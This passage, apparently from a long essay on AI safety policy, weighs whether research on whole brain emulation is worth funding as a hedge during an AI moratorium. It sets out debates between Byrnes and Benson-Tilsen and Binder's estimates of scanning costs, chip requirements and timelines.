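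They also disagree about whether understanding human drives would solve alignment. Byrnes separates the goals developers give an AI from the machinery it uses to pursue them. Developers need the machinery to build AGI, but they don't need to know which goals would make it kind, so he thinks research on goals can proceed without bringing AGI much closer. Benson-Tilsen thinks this research is probably safe because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, but that it will fail partly for the same reason. Without studying that core, he argues, researchers cannot tell what a very intelligent mind would end up wanting once it could examine and change itself.

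Byrnes responded that people hand the world to each new generation without any such theory. Benson-Tilsen answered that we know roughly what the next generation will value because they are human, but we can't assume the same about a mind built from scratch. This reply is fair, and it also gives the main reason uploads are attractive.

### How many years a connectome is worth

The two men also set different prices on time. Benson-Tilsen would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years, though he warned that these numbers might be a caricature of the choice. Suppose each additional year before AGI improves humanity's prospects by *v* percentage points. A project that improves them by *g* points but brings AGI forward by *t* years is worthwhile when

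*g* > *vt*

With his numbers, *g* is 0.1 and *t* is 2, so the project is worthwhile only if a year is worth less than 0.05 points. If a connectome would add one point and *t* were only one month, the project would be worthwhile unless a year was worth more than 12 points. So the two could agree about the value of time and still disagree about connectomics, because they expect such different values of *g* and *t*.

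Benson-Tilsen distrusts most estimates of this kind. Researchers have often said that their work would speed up AI slightly but advance alignment a lot, and he thinks the results were bad. He compares a funder to a buyer at a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal somewhere but the buyer cannot tell which car it is. He now thinks that even the logical induction paper probably should not have been published. Byrnes considers this an overreaction. He would treat speeding up AI as a very large harm, but not an infinite one, and would judge each proposal on its merits.

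Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, while Byrnes puts the chance of that slightly below 50%. Byrnes wants to begin connectomics now because a basic human connectome might not be ready until 2040, 2050 or later. He thinks smarter people trying to solve alignment decades from now would want that data too.

### What a ban could cover

Benson-Tilsen has hoped for a long delay since at least 2024, when he asked readers of the forum LessWrong what a law against AGI research might look like. He wanted a ban on research that aims to create something more generally capable than humanity. He was not asking about export controls on chips, inspections of data centres or tests of commercial products. He had already asked between five and ten people, some of whom knew about policy, and none had thought about the question.

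He thought a law could slow researchers down even if some evaded it, because researchers like to publish and to feel that society approves of their work. He also thought courts might be able to handle the vagueness of "trying to build AGI", as they handle intent in other crimes. The definition would have to cover an AI scientist that only answers questions, or companies could avoid the ban by calling their system a tool.

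One reader stressed that making such research illegal in the United States is different from ensuring that nobody anywhere does it, including intelligence agencies. American export rules once banned sending strong encryption software abroad, but people did it anyway. Another reader said that Chinese dynasties had controlled saltpetre and kept gunpowder recipes secret. Someone replied that China had maintained these controls for 880 years before suffering for it in the Opium Wars, whereas even 20 years would be a good result for an AGI ban. The comparison is loose, because China's own armies used gunpowder throughout.

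Byrnes also cites the encryption rules, which he says were totally ineffective before a court struck them down. He thinks an indefinite delay would require shutting down basic AI research everywhere, which he considers extremely unlikely. He points out that governments still permit basic research that might lead to cheap uranium enrichment or home-made plagues, and that nobody is responsible for checking it. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a permanent halt is unrealistic, but thinks a treaty, professional norms and social stigma together could delay AGI considerably. The encryption case is consistent with his view, because many programmers thought those rules were absurd and took pride in breaking them. A ban that most researchers supported might work much better.

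Byrnes doubts that such support would reach the right people. People developing alternatives to language models can tell campaigners they dislike language models too, and most sincerely believe their own approach is safer. If the public turned against today's AI, companies building brain-inspired AI could benefit.

A ban based on intent might not cover emulation research, because someone who wants to upload a person is not trying to build an AGI from scratch. But Benson-Tilsen thinks such work would lead to AGI just as surely. The law he wants would therefore have to restrict some research based on what it is likely to produce, whatever the researchers intend, and officials would have to decide which neuroscience is too dangerous.

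Benson-Tilsen opposes only research that substantially erodes the protection humanity gets from not understanding the brain's algorithms. He welcomes general neuroscience, especially if it helps to make biological people smarter. He would even accept some risk from brain-computer interfaces if they could raise intelligence, though he does not see how they would. Byrnes expects smarter people to improve AI as well as alignment, which would leave humanity in much the same position. For Benson-Tilsen's plan to work, the ban would also have to apply to people whose intelligence had been enhanced.

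## A 2026 estimate of cost, timing and value under a moratorium

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Damon Binder finds nearly all the value of early investment in emulation in one scenario, in which governments halt AI worldwide, the halt lasts until emulation works, and the uploads then make humanity much safer. He expects emulation research to make little difference in most futures. He also expects it to make almost no difference to AI developers, whereas Benson-Tilsen expects it to help them a great deal.

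Binder is almost certainly the person who posts as djbinder, because the djbinder forum profile and AI Frontiers' author biography, *Damon Binder*, both list a doctorate in physics, a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute and a job at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic, and Binder calls the results rough. Few people have probably checked the numbers, since one reader who thought the post correct and important remarked that almost nobody was reading it.

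### The price of a scan

A human brain fills about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Binder starts with electron microscopes that image up to 200 million voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, a second. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ of them. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one microscope would need

5 × 10¹⁷ / (2 × 10⁸ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 80 years

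and twenty would need four. Binder writes as if twenty microscopes had actually done this, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, projected in 2023 that twenty microscopes would take about five years. An American government programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Binder puts the cost at roughly $100 billion, which is consistent with microscopes that cost about $1 million each, last four years and cost the same amount again to maintain over that time. With $10 million microscopes, the top of his price range, the scan would cost nearly $1 trillion.

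| Method | Tissue per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 6 mm³ | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with ordinary optics | 1.3 mm³ | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 75 mm³ | 16,000 |

Nobody has yet built the combination in the last row. The faster microscopes are 56 times as fast as the ordinary ones but do not yet show enough detail to trace every neuron. If engineers can make them work on highly expanded tissue, 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each could scan a brain in a year for about $4 billion. Manufacturers produce only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Antibodies can label four to six kinds of protein in one pass, and if the functional model needs more kinds, the time and cost rise in proportion.

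Technicians or robots would also have to cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks and spend about two hours handling each one, which is a year's work for 1,000 to 2,000 people. The appendix contains at least one error. A one-millimetre block that swells sixteenfold becomes 1.6 centimetres wide, not 16, so the laboratory would hold about 27 litres of gel at a time, not 27 cubic metres. The error doesn't affect the cost estimates, but it is a reason to treat the appendices with some caution.

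Scanning is far behind these plans. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* reports that the company has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, which it believes is nearly half of all the neural tissue ever scanned. Eon's array of microscopes now images one cubic millimetre a month. At that speed, a mouse brain would take 42 years and a human brain 100,000 years.

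### Why the rules for learning are the main unknown

More microscopes would speed up a scan. Binder is less sure what would speed up the other half of the work, finding the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. To see how a synapse changes in a week, a researcher would have to image it at the beginning and the end, but the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue the first time. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, though neurons may behave differently there than in a brain.

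Small errors in these rules may do a lot of damage. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak, which suggests the brain's moment-to-moment signalling is fairly robust. By contrast, a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects a person's cognitive style.

Binder's preferred method is brute force. Robots would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a set way, wait, then preserve it and examine its molecules. Each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million in all, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which is more than the scan would cost.

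Nobody knows whether learning the rules for every type of neuron in the human brain would take closer to a million measurements or a hundred million. Neuroscientists worked out the classic timing rule for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, but they haven't learned the full rules for even one type of neuron. The human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types. With a thousand types and a thousand measurements of each, a million would be enough. If a neuron's rules also depend on the type of neuron sending the signal, there are a million combinations, and a hundred measurements of each makes a hundred million.

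Simulating the chemistry inside a synapse would show every step of a change, while an experiment shows only the end result. But one simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million if programmers adapted the software to run on AI chips, which they have not yet done, and 10 to 100 times more with the current software. Better algorithms could greatly reduce that cost, so advanced AI might help here without the wait of one to three months for each batch of cells to mature.

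Most of the cost may be a one-time expense. Binder thinks people differ mainly in their wiring, so the rules learned for one upload would largely work for the next.

### What a team of uploads would cost

A simple simulation would update all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, and moving that much data would take millions of chips. Binder's main saving is to update a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Cortical neurons fire just one to five times a second, so this removes nearly all the work. The remaining problem is memory. With lower-precision numbers, the state of the synapses takes up about 3.5 petabytes, and a high-end H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes:

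3.5 × 10¹⁵ / (80 × 10⁹) ≈ 44,000 chips

Binder rounds this to 40,000. He reaches 20,000 or 10,000 by deleting the weakest synapses, a step nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. The estimate of $300 million of hardware per upload, used in many of the earlier comparisons, depends on that step.

Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* summarises a 2026 mouse experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, yet the memories survived. If memories are that redundant, an upload might also keep them after some of its synapses were pruned. But the memories may have depended partly on something other than those synapses, in which case a scan would have to capture more than the wiring.

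The table assumes a rental price of $2 per chip per hour and 8,760 hours in a year.

| Pruning | Chips per upload | Cost per hour | One upload for a year | Ten uploads for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10,000 | $20,000 | $175 million | $1.75 billion |
| Moderate | 20,000 | $40,000 | $350 million | $3.5 billion |
| None | 40,000 | $80,000 | $700 million | $7 billion |

Buying the chips would be cheaper for a long project. At $30,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, or $120 million a year over five years, excluding electricity.

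Running uploads faster than human speed would make up for some of this, but Binder thinks current connections between chips limit an upload to about five times human speed. The simulation has to finish one step before it can start the next, and each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, and simulating the neurons alone takes 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed, the chips would have 10 microseconds per step. At a hundred times, they would have one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network.

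This is a serious problem for the older proposals. Salamon and Shulman's four-year lead would give emulations 4,000 years of thinking at a thousand times human speed, but only 20 years at five times human speed. Purpose-built chips might run emulations faster, but a halt like the one in MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research on them.

Binder also considers compressing an upload by training a smaller network to imitate it. The savings could be large, because his simulation uses about a thousand times more computing than a well-known estimate of what is needed to match the brain's abilities. He thinks a compressed copy might reproduce a person's next few seconds with fairly little computing. But the network might need examples from an upload that had lived for years to learn how the person's beliefs change over that time, which would be expensive and perhaps cruel.

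Binder sees no economic role for uploads where AI is legal, because the 20,000 chips needed to run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A halt would remove that competition and free some of the chips. He expects the world to have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 uploads if the chips were used for nothing else. If a halt made a quarter of the chips available, they could run 500 uploads.

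### How far the animal work has got

Researchers have come closest to an emulation in animals with fewer than a million neurons. In 2024 a group at Berkeley published a model of the fruit fly brain that used the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons. When they fed it simulated sugar signals, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced grooming. But as Schons points out, they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding, and the model could not fly, court or learn. Eon's claim to have brought a fly's brain back digitally appears to refer to the same model, and is far too generous a description of it.

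The roundworm has only about 300 neurons but is still difficult to record. The best recordings capture about half of them in a worm held still, and less than a third in one that can move, because it twists its body faster than software can follow. Critics often cite the lack of a worm emulation as a sign that the field is stuck. Schons replies that a small animal can be harder to record than a larger one. That is a fair point, but it also means that success in one species may not carry over to the next.

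Zebrafish larvae may give the best test. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research centre recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva as it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. They expected to finish the connectome in 2026. A dataset like this lets modellers predict activity from wiring and check the prediction against the same brain. Mouse models cover only parts of the brain, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

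Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or fish larva within three to eight years, given about $100 million. Muir (2026) is similarly hopeful about small animals and suggests that human emulation might happen in our lifetime. Muir's article, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, comes from the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle. The two opinions are not independent, because the article features Anton Arkhipov, who wrote the 2025 review with Schons, Zanichelli and others.

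### Whether AI is shortening the work

AI has already reduced the human work needed to map a brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, and that the human labour of correcting traced neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER has since cut that labour about eightyfold, which would reduce its cost to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million using this software, expansion microscopy and E11 Bio's protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own colour. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

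A human connectome would require more than an eightyfold improvement. Dividing Binder's 300 billion hours of checking by 80 still leaves 3.75 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.9 million people. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human connectome at $86 billion. Reducing that to $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron.

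AI has done much less for recording neural activity. Optical methods can now measure a million neurons in a mouse 20 times a second. Schons estimates that recording a human brain properly would mean measuring 86 billion neurons 200 times a second, or 860,000 times as much data. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the announcement of the review's final version, says it is plausible that someone will record every neuron in a small brain in the next few years. For mammals, researchers will have to infer activity from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

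Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If mapping, recording and modelling each took ten years, one after another, and AI made the mapping a hundred times faster, the total would fall from 30 years to just over 20. To shorten it much further, AI would also have to speed up the modelling and the laboratory work, and there is little sign of that yet.

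### The length of the halt

Schons's optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. Sandberg's older median estimate, 2064, falls well inside that range. The Berkeley workshop's estimate of about ten years and $2–4 billion looks very optimistic by comparison.

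The table takes 2048 as the optimistic date and starts the halt in January 2027. It uses the 2% yearly risk of collapse from the earlier example.

| First human emulation | Length of halt | Chance that the halt lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 21 years | 65% |
| 2068 | 41 years | 44% |
| 2098 | 71 years | 24% |

The median Metaculus forecast for general AI is November 2030, 17 to 67 years before these dates. Binder's dates for emulation come largely from Schons, so the two are not independent evidence that emulation is decades away.

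These halts are minimums, because the first human emulation would probably not be an upload of a particular person. Schons expects a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories or character. Copying a particular person would be a further step, which has no estimated date. Binder adds that the first emulation would probably be unable to learn. He may be too pessimistic, since Schons says any viable emulation must include changes in neural wiring. The uploads would also need time to work on alignment. If they needed ten years, even the optimistic halt would last until 2058.

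In his second timetable, Binder assumes AGI has already been built and is working on the problem. Finding the rules for learning would take 3 to 12 months, testing them on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a person another 2 to 4, for a total of 7 to 20 months. He thinks the low end requires almost everything to work the first time, and elsewhere he allows several years. Finishing the scan in three months would require about 64,000 of the faster microscopes. Metaculus forecasters are more doubtful, giving a 4.5% chance of uploading within five years of AGI.

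The necessary halt could last 20 to 70 years if it starts now, or perhaps only a few if it starts once AGI exists. The later halt would require an unusual policy, with governments letting people use AGI for neuroscience but not to build better AI. If governments trusted an AGI to design an upload, they might also trust it to work on alignment directly. One partial reason to treat the two differently is that researchers can test an AGI's neuroscience on mice before they use it on a person, but experiments on mice can't show that a superintelligence is safe.

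### What $100 million would buy

Binder assumes a late halt and thinks $100 million spent before AGI would help very little, because an AGI could quickly redo most earlier work. If AGI is five years away, he guesses that the whole field will spend $250 million by then and that everything it learns will save one month afterwards. An extra $100 million would be slightly under 30% of the new total, so he estimates that it would save 0.3 months.

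Those nine days matter only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before the uploads were ready. If the halt has a chance *h* of collapsing each month, the uploads take *T* months and the money saves *Δ* months, the chance that the money makes the difference is about

*hΔe*^(−*hT*)

This is small for a very stable halt, which would have lasted anyway, and for a very fragile one, which would collapse too early either way. It is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, reaching about 0.9% with *T* at 12 months and *Δ* at 0.3. Binder uses 0.3%, since *h* is unlikely to be exactly 1/*T*.

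He then puts a 10% chance on uploads offering a safety benefit that nothing cheaper could provide, and a 10% chance on the world managing a moratorium if so. In that scenario, he supposes, having uploads in time lowers the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe by 1,000 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Multiplying these together gives

10% × 10% × 1,000 × 0.3% = 0.03 basis points

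for $100 million, or 0.3 per billion dollars. A smaller gift does better per dollar because the field is so small. Binder credits $10 million with 0.15 months, which comes to 1.5 basis points per billion and might be worth funding. A full billion saves only half a month, and its return falls to 0.05.

The three largest inputs are guesses, and the estimate is proportional to each. Someone closer to Soares's view might assume a 50% chance that uploads are useful, a 30% chance of a moratorium and a benefit of 3,000 basis points, which would make the estimate 45 times higher, at 13.5 per billion.

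The timing of the halt matters too. Suppose governments halt AI before AGI, so that people have to do the research themselves over 25 years, and $100 million spent now saves two of those years. This is not absurd, because the field's annual budget is only in the low tens of millions. With a 2% yearly risk of collapse, the chance that the money makes the difference is

0.02 × 2 × *e*^(−0.5) ≈ 2.4%

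or eight times Binder's figure. If his other inputs stay the same, the value rises to 2.4 basis points per billion. A 25-year halt is surely less likely than a one-year halt, but even if it were a fifth as likely, the result would be about 0.5, still above his estimate. The case for early funding is therefore stronger for people who want the kind of halt MIRI proposes than for people who expect a short pause at the end.

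Binder leaves out the moral status of uploads, any new dangers they might bring, and other benefits of the research. A reader of *Digital people could make AI safer* suggested that the neuroscience could be useful long before anyone emulates a brain, for instance by leading to fast brain-computer interfaces that might help with alignment. Binder does estimate that spillover from $100 million of research would speed up AI by about one day, which Benson-Tilsen would probably consider far too low.

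### Whether uploads deserve more trust than AI

The 10% chance that uploads are useful at all reflects Binder's doubts about trusting them. He grants that an upload might have two advantages over AI, since it is a particular person whose identity and expertise carry over, and it has human values from the start. But the copy has to be very accurate to keep either advantage, and he thinks an imperfect one might be effectively drunk or insane. Making an upload smarter would alter it far more than any drug alters a person, and he expects the effects to be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose design is under engineers' control.

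He also argues that by the time anyone can upload a person, developers will have put much more work into designing, aligning and testing AI, and will be able to see more of what happens inside it. Researchers can study human values without killing anyone by interviewing living people, and language models have already learned a lot about morality from human writing.

Several of these arguments are weakest under a global moratorium, the one scenario where he thinks uploads would matter. Governments would probably impose a moratorium because they did not trust developers to align AI, so uploads should not be compared with a well-tested and reliable AI. The argument about visibility is also weaker than it looks. An upload is software, so its operators could record every synapse and replay any thought. They would lack experience in interpreting the recordings, but a long halt would give them time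 to gain it.

Benson-Tilsen's doubts about human character are harder to answer, though in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* he still judges that a true upload would be very helpful. Readers of other posts worried about copying errors, isolation and power. Nobody has evidence about how a person behaves as software. Schons became interested in emulation mainly as a way to limit the dangers of AI, but is now less certain that it would help because AI is developing so fast. The essay bases its case mainly on medicine and science.

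Under a moratorium, uploads would also have to compete with human experts. At Binder's middle price, ten uploads would cost $3.5 billion a year, and at five times human speed they would gain 50 years of experience between them in that time. The same money would employ 8,750 human experts at $200 an hour, and they could start immediately. The uploads would therefore be worth the money only if they were exceptional people or the project had managed to make them smarter, and the values of those made smarter would be the hardest to check.
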